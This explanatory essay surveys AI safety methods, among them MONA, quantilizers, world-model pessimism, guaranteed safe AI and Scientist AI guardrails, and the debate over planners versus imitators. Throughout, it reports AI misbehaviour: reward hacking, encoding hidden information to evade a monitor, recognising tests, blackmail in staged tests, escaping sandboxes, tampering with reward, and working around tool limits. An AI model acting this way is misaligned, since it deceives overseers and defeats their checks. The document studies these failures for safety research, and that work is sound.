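- **Writing tests, then code.** A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, even if they covered little. Ordinary training taught it to write trivially easy tests and bad programs. MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of proper tests.
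- **Loan applications.** The same model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model hid nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality caught almost none of this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.
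- **Camera Dropbox.** In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the game when a box went in. The hack was to block the camera with one box and then push in both.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the original team's released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the game 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

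MONA depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hack returned.

Real overseers are also imperfect. Heath replaced perfect approval with a trained classifier and saw no hacking, but the best agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails this often has little opportunity to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might restore the agent's ability, the hacking or both.

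MONA gives up good strategies that its overseer can't recognise in advance. In its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA can still improve on imitation. If the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after taking over from each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. However, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, whose failures they considered limited and mostly detectable.

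It also does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that simply contains the expected answers. An agent might also mislead its overseer into approving a bad action. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

### Penalising disagreement between world models

These leashes mainly guard against a faulty objective. Pessimistic planning guards against a faulty world model. Engineers train several models on the same data and penalise plans on which they disagree, because they expect disagreement where the data was thin:

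$$\min_a\ \bar C(a) + \lambda\,u(a)$$

Here $\bar C(a)$ is the average predicted cost of plan $a$, $u(a)$ is the disagreement and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose three models predict that the chance of contact on the coffee robot's straight route is 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. With a collision counting as 100 seconds, the route's predicted costs are 10, 11 and 18. Their average is 13, which is lower than the table route's 15, so an ordinary planner picks the straight route. Let $u$ be the gap between the highest and lowest predicted costs. It is 8 for the straight route and zero for the table route, where all three models predict the same cost. With $\lambda = 0.5$, adding $\lambda u$ to the average raises the straight route's score to 17, so the robot goes around the table.

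In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used this penalty to train a walking policy for a four-legged robot entirely inside a learned model. They measured disagreement among five prediction networks. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high predicted rewards but failed badly outside the model, often colliding with things or not walking at all. At 2.0 or above, it became too cautious to learn well. A value in between worked, and the team ran the resulting policy on a real robot.

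Two later studies question how far to trust disagreement among the networks. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced the robot's world model and found that disagreement correctly indicated which predictions were worse but understated the size of the errors. This was partly because the released software feeds the networks' average prediction back to all of them, so their disagreement doesn't grow over a long prediction the way the error does.

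*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) found a more serious failure. Khan and Šiljak trained three versions of DINO-WM's predictor on the block-pushing task Push-T, then made the simulated floor slippery. Errors in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times their normal level, while disagreement among the predictors fell to 0.77 times its normal level. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The predictors weren't using the way the block responded to pushes, so they all missed the change in friction. Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more varied set of models to fix this. Even on a normal floor, disagreement was a fair guide to error one step ahead but close to useless over the long imagined sequences a planner needs.

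Pessimism can also protect against errors in a learned objective. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model pick the best. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with all 512 answers, because more answers gave the reward model more chances to pick a bad one it overrated. Subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the language model's typical ones raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%.

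Most of that gain came from the penalty alone. Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model gave 80.3%. On a set of unrelated reasoning tasks, the same method gave 22.1%, compared with 11.0% for the combination and 1.7% for the reward model alone. When the objective is poor enough, it may be best not to optimise it at all.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Assumes | Prevents | Gives up |
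|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | The human baseline rarely causes harm, and $D$ describes it accurately | Strongly favouring actions that people rarely take | Plans much rarer than $q$ among people |
| KL penalty | The base model gives almost no probability to harmful behaviour, even in new situations | Large average drift from human-like behaviour | High-reward behaviour far from the base model |
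| MONA | An overseer can judge each step without seeing its results | Incentives to set up hacks that pay off later | Good strategies that the overseer can't recognise |
| Pessimism through disagreement | The models disagree wherever they are wrong | Plans that exploit errors on which the models differ | Good plans in unfamiliar territory |

Pessimism about the world model does not protect against the plan in Byrnes's heroin example, because every model could correctly predict that the patients will seem grateful. A quantilizer would almost never choose that plan, since hardly anyone would. A quantilizer helps less in the slippery-floor case, because an ordinary human push can go wrong when the floor has changed.

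A designer can combine methods, for instance by adding a penalty for disagreement between predictors and then quantilizing over plans. The combination still depends on learned parts in unfamiliar situations, where Cohen's imitator allows too much and Khan and Šiljak's predictors agree on the wrong answer. Asking a person for help is the safest response there, but the agent first has to detect that the situation is unfamiliar.

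## Checking a planning system before and during use

Designers build all of those limits into the planner. An engineer, a regulator or a second program may also check from outside what the planner is about to do. In one respect this is easier than checking a policy, because a planner must predict an outcome and score it before choosing an action, and software can save both the prediction and the score.

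The coffee robot's saved record might show the route around the table, 14 seconds, a 0.01 chance of contact and a total cost of 15. If it showed the straight route with a 0.02 chance of contact, an inspector who knew the kitchen could stop the robot and look for the fault in its world model. The copying robot's record would hold only an image and a movement. Engineers could attach a world model to that robot, as they do for a safety filter, but the robot would not use the predictions to choose its movements. A planner uses the saved numbers to choose its plan, so they explain the choice. A language model, by contrast, may write its reasons after choosing an action.

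A world model may also be simpler than a policy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that the rules of chess are less complex than a policy that plays chess well. It adds that researchers have to find out case by case whether this holds in other domains.

### When the record is any use

LeWorldModel's record of a plan would be a series of lists of 192 numbers. To read it, an inspector needs a second network that draws each predicted state as a picture, flags unsafe states or describes them in words. That network can leave out the person at the counter, just as the encoder can. The record also covers only the steps that were planned, and the critic represents everything after them as a single number that nobody can break down into events.

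A robot that replans every second also leaves no time for a person to approve each plan. People would have to read the records afterwards or check only the upper level of a hierarchical planner, where subgoals are fewer and last longer.

The checker only has to examine the plan the planner chose, not the thousands the search considered. But if the checker rejects that plan, the planner may submit another. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 1% of bad plans, and its mistakes are independent. If the planner submits 20 bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 18%, and with 200 it is 87%. If the planner can consult the checker without limit, passing the check becomes part of the search's objective, and the search can exploit the checker's mistakes.

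### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want something stronger than inspection. Testers had examined ChatGPT for months before its release, they note, and users got around its safeguards within a day. They propose that a safety-critical AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee, built from three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what the modellers are unsure about.
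- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. Unlike an open-ended reward, it must be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system gains nothing by pushing further.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a planner, the guarantee could take the form

$$\max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P_M(\text{violation} \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) \le \delta$$

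where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of world models and $\delta$ is the permitted risk. Using a set helps with people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The modeller can list what the person at the counter might do, such as standing still, turning round or stepping back, without giving each a probability. The plan then has to be safe enough in every case.

Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options:

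| Part | Near the bottom of the scale | Near the top |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | Judges' intuitions | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The robot planner that Nath and colleagues built has small versions of all three parts. Its verifier gives a probability bound, but its world model ranks near the bottom of the scale. The bound requires errors in use to resemble the recorded ones. To make this more plausible, they collected the recordings from randomised runs with varied starting points and goals.

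### A proof about a small program

Translating software from the language C to the language Rust is one of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Take a C function that receives a number $i$ and returns the $i$th item in a list of ten temperature readings, counting from 0. The check would go as follows:

1. Engineers write the world model, which here means the inputs that the program can receive. They state that $i$ is always a whole number from 0 to 9, though an attacker may choose which.
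2. They write the specification. For every permitted $i$, the Rust version must return the same reading as the C version, and it must never read memory outside the list.
3. A language model writes the Rust version.
4. The verifier searches for a permitted input that breaks the specification. If it finds one, the language model tries again. If it proves that there is none, it outputs the proof.

Engineers could try every input if there were only ten, but real programs have far too many. A few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model or even understand the proof.

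If the function receives $i = 12$ in use, the C version reads whatever lies beyond the list, while the Rust version would normally stop with an error. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because the engineers' world model excluded it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 0.37. LeCun used the same formula to argue against language models. Here too, errors may not be independent or fatal, but a guarantee has to allow for the possibility that they are.

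### Can anyone model people or biology well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that we have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes the same objection about biology. He says that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and that the proofs some people hope for would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

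Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the general objection. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that an AI could be a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require an accurate world model, so accurate models must be possible. They add that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

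The second answer is the weakest. An AI might contain an accurate model that nobody can read. Attacking can also take less knowledge than proving safety. A crude model might be enough to find one poisonous molecule, while proving that a molecule is harmless requires accounting for everything it could do in a body.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied to Dickson in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He wrote that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026.

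Better provers don't answer another commenter's objection. A programmer can prove that a program meets its specification, but a proof that it won't trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database would have to cover every system the program might touch. The commenter considers the same problem much harder for a piece of synthetic DNA. When someone asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he was focusing on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. That aim is more achievable, but it leaves out most of what a household robot or a medical adviser would do.

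### Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

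That aim has changed. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leadership said it would probably have selected no team for the machine-learning strand, because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply most of the abilities the programme needed. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million for that strand had gone to tools for modelling and verification, and that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical equipment, though the first-round projects continue.

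The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where the world model is mostly other software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code on millions of Android devices. Before AI could help with such proofs, formally verified components in an American military research programme, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, the difficulty has been that writing proofs takes disproportionately more effort as systems get larger.

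The physical side has produced fewer results. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and picked out promising uses. It was still building and testing systems with industrial partners, so it has not yet demonstrated a planner working under a guarantee. The programme ends in late 2027.

Ammann expects that once AI can easily search for proofs, the hard part for people will be examining the specifications and assumptions, where a mistake would make a correct proof worthless. One type of specification she describes limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, similar to the test Bengio proposes.

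### Scientist AI

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a checker that has no goals of its own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed with a simple description of it, in which a user enters a statement and the system returns the probability that the statement is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training is unlikely to give such a predictor hidden aims.

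The Scientist AI design would change the predictor's training data. An ordinary language model trained on "this wax is safe at 90°C" learns to write similar sentences. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that a particular author made this claim on a particular date. The predictor would have to estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why people wrote what they did. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of running programs would be recorded as facts. This should keep the predictor from adopting the goals that people express in text.

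Training would also never reward the predictor for causing one outcome over another, though the predictor could learn to forecast what an answer would cause. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes, and even choosing between trained versions by how well each did after release.

Used as a guardrail, the predictor estimates $p_a$, the probability of harm if another agent's action goes ahead, and $p_0$, the probability if it doesn't. Ordinary code blocks the action if

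$$\ln\frac{p_a}{1-p_a} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

Suppose $\alpha = 3$, so that an action may raise the odds of harm by a factor of at most about 20. In the kitchen, let $p_0$ be 0.001. The straight route has a 0.30 risk of harm and scores 6.1, so the guardrail blocks it. The table route has a 0.01 risk and scores 2.3, so it goes ahead. On a motorway, where stopping might carry a risk of 0.20, driving on at a risk of 0.30 scores only 0.5, so the guardrail doesn't force a dangerous stop. But the rule can be too strict about tiny risks. It also blocks an action that raises a risk from one in a billion to one in ten million, which scores 4.6.

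The safety theorem concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let serious harm past the guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a trillion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

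Those figures are invented, because nobody has measured either quantity. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, which are very unlikely to arise by accident. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. The inequality itself is easy to accept, so the case depends on these two arguments.

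The argument about coordination looks weaker if the errors can share a cause. A hundred independent mistakes, each with a probability of one in ten, would all happen together with probability $10^{-100}$. But a single feature in the network that lowers every estimate of harm from one kind of action could cause all hundred. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden optimiser inside the predictor would have to maintain a coherent pattern of wrong answers, which they expect to be rare at every level of training loss. It might also show up in the system's written explanations. They acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved this problem.

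Their proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, human misuse or agents that developers build on top of the predictor, all of which matter for a guardrail. It compares the predictor with the best estimate from the available data, which could itself miss a danger. Most importantly, it excludes adversarial queries. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a director of LawZero, Bengio's organisation, calls the Scientist AI the ideal way to monitor frontier systems. A capable agent under such a monitor would have a reason to look for actions, or descriptions of them, that the monitor wrongly accepts.

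### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million more (LawZero, 2026). Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

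The organisation's main published work on the Scientist AI is theoretical. The 2026 paper specifies what converting raw text into attributed claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it, and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that can be added to existing models. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an admiring article from November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, nobody can compare the guardrail's error rate with that of an ordinary language model doing the same job.

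In one of LawZero's experiments on other developers' models, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of open language models while the models processed one sentence in a text. They switched off some of the activity or added noise, and asked the models which sentence was affected. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers sometimes switch off activity in this way during training, the researchers discuss whether a model could use such a signal to tell that it is being trained.

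### Tests that a planner could recognise

A planner that could tell when people were training or testing it would undermine the usual way of checking AI systems. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Russell built a policy proposal on this possibility in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in 2024. They are concerned with agents that plan over long periods much better than people do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

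1. An agent that pursues a long-term goal has an incentive to escape human control if it gets the chance, because people might otherwise withhold its reward or switch it off.
2. A safe test can't give the agent a real chance to escape, so it differs from the situation that matters.
3. A sufficiently capable agent could notice the difference and behave well until the test was over.
4. A test that did give it a real chance would itself be dangerous.

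The testers would then learn almost nothing from good behaviour in a safe test, since safe and unsafe agents would both pass. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about systems that detect features found only in the test environment.

The conclusion to draw from passed tests depends on how reliably the agent recognises tests. If an unsafe agent fails to recognise one test in ten and misbehaves in each one it misses, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 independent tests. An agent could avoid being caught by behaving well whenever it was in doubt, but then it would also behave well in use for as long as the doubt lasted. Tests are therefore much more informative when they look like ordinary work, though they lose most of this advantage if the agent can check whether its actions have real effects.

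Current evidence supports part of the argument. Bengio and colleagues cite studies in which models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. The experiment in which researchers disturbed models' activity is weaker evidence, because the researchers asked the models directly about the disturbance and didn't test whether the models would act on it.

The argument also applies to tests of behaviour, but with a planner, engineers may be able to examine the world model too. If the model represented whether a test was under way, an engineer could change that variable to indicate no test and run the search again. A worse plan would be a warning that the system might behave worse outside tests. This requires a world model that people can read and edit, which the most capable planners may not have.

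In their *Science* article, Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. No government has enacted such a ban. Developers have continued to train agents by reinforcement learning on longer tasks, and ARIA has given up its assumption that companies might withhold high-risk AI from the public. The proposal's influence is clearer in engineering. In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, which Cohen co-wrote, a rule against training on consequences keeps the predictor from becoming the kind of agent that he and his colleagues wanted to ban.

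### Testing in a learned simulator

Cars and robots are hard to test for safety because dangerous failures are rare. According to Sifakis, safety-critical systems need failure rates of around $10^{-8}$ per hour. To show this with 95% confidence by driving, a company would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars running day and night would take over three years to drive that long, and a major change to the software could mean starting again.

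Developers therefore also test in simulators, including learned ones such as Waymo's world model. Suppose a hazard appears once in a million hours of driving, and the car crashes in 10% of simulated encounters with it. This hazard alone adds $10^{-7}$ failures per hour, ten times the allowance. Developers can measure the crash rate in a simulator in an afternoon, but they need real-world data to know how often the hazard appears.

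The simulator's own errors limit what such a test can establish. If $\varepsilon$ is the rate at which the simulator shows a safe outcome where a real car would crash, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + \varepsilon$$

Running more simulations gives a better estimate of $p_{\text{sim}}$ but does not reduce $\varepsilon$. To measure $\varepsilon$, engineers have to compare simulated outcomes with real ones, and they have the fewest real outcomes for the rare events they need the simulator for. A model trained on little footage of tornadoes may generate a convincing tornado but still get the grip of a wet road wrong.

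People can also change how they behave once self-driving cars arrive. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who become more aggressive around the cars as they get used to them. A simulator trained on earlier traffic would not include this change.

Testing a planner in the same world model it plans with is unreliable, because the test shares the model's errors. The Doom controller that learned to exploit flaws in its imagined game would have passed such a test easily, even though it failed in the real game. A separate simulator trained on different data would be more likely to expose these errors.

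Because some errors will get past any test, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend continuing to check the system during use. A monitor compares the world model's predictions with sensor readings and hands control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. In a car, the backup has to bring the vehicle safely to a stop, because simply switching off the controller at speed would cause a crash. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. This shortens the period over which the world model's predictions must be accurate.

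## Whether planners or imitators are easier to keep safe

LeCun and Byrnes both think that the way an agent chooses its actions largely determines how safe it can be, but they rank planners and imitators in opposite order. LeCun's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers make a language model safe by training it to respond well to sample prompts.
2. Training can cover only a tiny part of the prompts that people might type.
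3. Nobody can therefore be sure how the model will behave on the rest.
4. A planner has to satisfy its guardrails every time it acts, whatever the request.
5. A planner's behaviour can therefore be assured in a way that a language model's can't.

Byrnes set out his argument in February 2026, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*:

1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences isn't acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
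2. Only two explanations hold up in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants.
3. An imitator picks up human restraint along with human skill.
4. Search is ruthless by default, because it looks for whatever maximises the objective.
5. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence has to come from search.
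6. Superintelligence will therefore be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes counts both planning and reinforcement learning as search. He thinks search makes even a harmless-sounding objective ruthless. In his example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because an objective can penalise only lies that are detected.

LeCun compares a language model with a planner whose guardrails are correct, whereas Byrnes expects the guardrails to be wrong because nobody knows what to write in a planner's intrinsic cost. Both could be right, since they have different planners in mind.

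### Covering every prompt

LeCun is right that no training set can cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of twenty tokens, and a training set could include only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones. But developers don't need to cover every prompt, because networks generalise. A model that has learned to refuse a request in English will often refuse it in Portuguese too. LeCun's point is that this generalisation isn't guaranteed.

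For a language model, an instruction is text that influences the next action but doesn't rule any action out. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives some evidence for this. Kouremetis ran 22 language models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. The strictest version, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more in response to an instruction not to.

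The premise about guardrails is weaker than it looks because planners, like imitators, depend on what their training data covers. A planner satisfies its guardrails in the real world only in situations where training on its recordings has made its world model and classifiers accurate.

LeCun's design has two advantages. A guardrail has a narrower task than a language model, since recognising that a robot is about to hit someone is easier than responding well to anything a person might type. A user also can't get around a planner's hard constraint by rewording the request, as long as the constraint doesn't depend on the request.

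However, developers can also check a language-model agent's actions one by one. After a series of incidents in July, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model is trying to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). This safety filter attached to a policy is another trained network and can make mistakes, but so can the classifier in a planner's guardrail.

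### How much language models owe to imitation

Byrnes puts a number on his claim about language models in an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2*. If a model produces something skilful, he writes, 99% of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. He supports this with partly invented figures for the probability that a network produces a hard mathematical proof: $10^{-50}$ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checked answers.

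In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance of success by $10^{47}$ and all later training multiplies it by 300. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for

$$\frac{47}{47 + \log_{10} 300} \approx 95\%$$

of the improvement. That is a little less than 99%, but it supports his general point, and so do the studies described earlier in which reinforcement learning mostly made small models more reliable at things they could already do. The evidence is weaker for long tasks and for the largest models.

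A small share of the improvement can still determine how an agent behaves. Suppose a pretrained model cheats once in 300 attempts and the checker rewards the cheat. If training made cheating 300 times more common, it would become the model's normal behaviour. The model could then have lost most of its restraint even though 95% of its ability came from imitation.

Byrnes accepts much of this. He distinguishes pleasant behaviour that lasts from pleasant behaviour that ends once the model would gain from betrayal. Human raters can't tell the two apart, so training on their ratings increases both. Training on checked results favours whatever succeeds, and he expects it to shift the balance towards betrayal. He thinks developers trade niceness for competence, and says he doesn't know whether they can gain competence without losing any niceness. By his account, then, human restraint offers less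 protection in agents trained heavily on outcomes than it did in early chatbots.

### Whether superintelligence needs search

Byrnes argues that imitation can't reach superintelligence. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in that position invented writing, mathematics and industry, but he thinks language models as we know them could not. His test is whether the models can keep building new fields on top of the ones they have just invented, so solving even a famous open problem wouldn't refute him.

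The models in the box would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that if they kept whatever seemed right, their errors would accumulate. So they would have to test ideas against results, and over the centuries the lessons from those tests would dilute what they had learned from human text. Eventually, nearly everything they did would come from the search for results.

Commenters under the essay reply that the goals a model develops after learning to imitate humans may stay human-like. People also learn from consequences, but social instincts keep most of them from becoming ruthless. A model that had picked up something similar from human text might interpret new experience in light of those values, as people do. One commenter gives better than even odds that this will work if developers keep training the model's character while it learns.

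Byrnes answers that language models can imitate a person before and after a month of studying category theory, but not the process of learning it. He argues that whatever replaces that process needs a standard of success, which amounts to an objective, and that enough training on this objective will remove the niceness. The commenter objects that developers can keep character training at a fixed share of total training, so its influence doesn't have to disappear.

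I think that reply defeats the claim of inevitability, since real developers can add human input and nothing obliges them to seal the box.

It doesn't show that character training would make an agent choose kindness whenever kindness and success conflict, and the network that scores character can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce cheating, which is an encouraging sign.

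The argument is also weaker where it claims that only imitation and search work. That claim covers only the methods that have worked so far, and designers can combine the two, as a quantilizer does.

### Whether imitation brings restraint

Human text contains plenty of deception, threats and self-preservation. In staged tests, Anthropic found that frontier models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now believes the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. It says newer models no longer do this. If Anthropic is right about the cause, this case counts against imitation, because the model copied how people write about machines rather than how most people behave.

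Predicting what a person will write is also a different task from being that person, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, which Byrnes cites as a more pessimistic view than his own. Someone who writes "the kettle boiled after 212 seconds" only has to read a stopwatch, while a model that predicts the number has to represent something about how kettles boil. To predict a swindler's letters, it has to represent what the swindler wants and what the victim believes. A good predictor may therefore work in a way that no human mind does, and it may write with restraint because it predicts that a decent person would, without caring about anyone.

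Byrnes isn't persuaded, because pretraining turns predictions directly into behaviour, so a model that predicts kind words will produce kind words. He concedes that a model may not generalise as a person would, citing the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The disagreement matters most in situations unlike anything in the training text, where there is the least evidence to support a forecast of decent behaviour.

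Language models can also imitate each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The habit carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

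The spread of cheating counts against imitation, since an agent that copies its colleagues will copy their misconduct. But imitating a teammate can't explain how the cheating began. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any cheating to copy.

A planner might be less likely to copy unsafe behaviour. Byrnes gives the example of watching a man queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but feels no pull to join the queue. Similarly, a planner that saw another robot cut close behind a person would learn what happened next, but would still score its own plans by its own objective. For the same reason, it wouldn't pick up good manners by watching, and it would cheat if it learned that cheating works and its objective didn't penalise it.

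### What training on outcomes does

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning teaches models to seek high scores from their grader, the automated process that evaluates their work. A model that seeks a high score and one that aims to do the job well behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

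They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without any safety training. The table shows how often each broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

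The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during reinforcement learning. In coding tests, the models also increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. This is good evidence against outcome training but little evidence against imitation, since both versions had the same pretraining. It also fits Byrnes's claim that search turns a rule against lying into a rule against unrewarded lying. But these versions never went through safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the models OpenAI released.

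In a related experiment, described in its August post, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's released models. This suggests that the misbehavior came more from faulty checks than from outcome training in general. But faulty checks are common. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks in over 10% of the environments it was using.

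The company's reports on real incidents are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that the model worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish the task as given. The company thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some cases.

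One would expect training that rewards finished tasks to produce persistence. But people work around restrictions too, and the October report doesn't include a comparison with a model trained only on text. As Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, the report also doesn't give the number of incidents Anthropic found or the share of runs in which they occurred. On its own, the report therefore isn't evidence against either kind of training.

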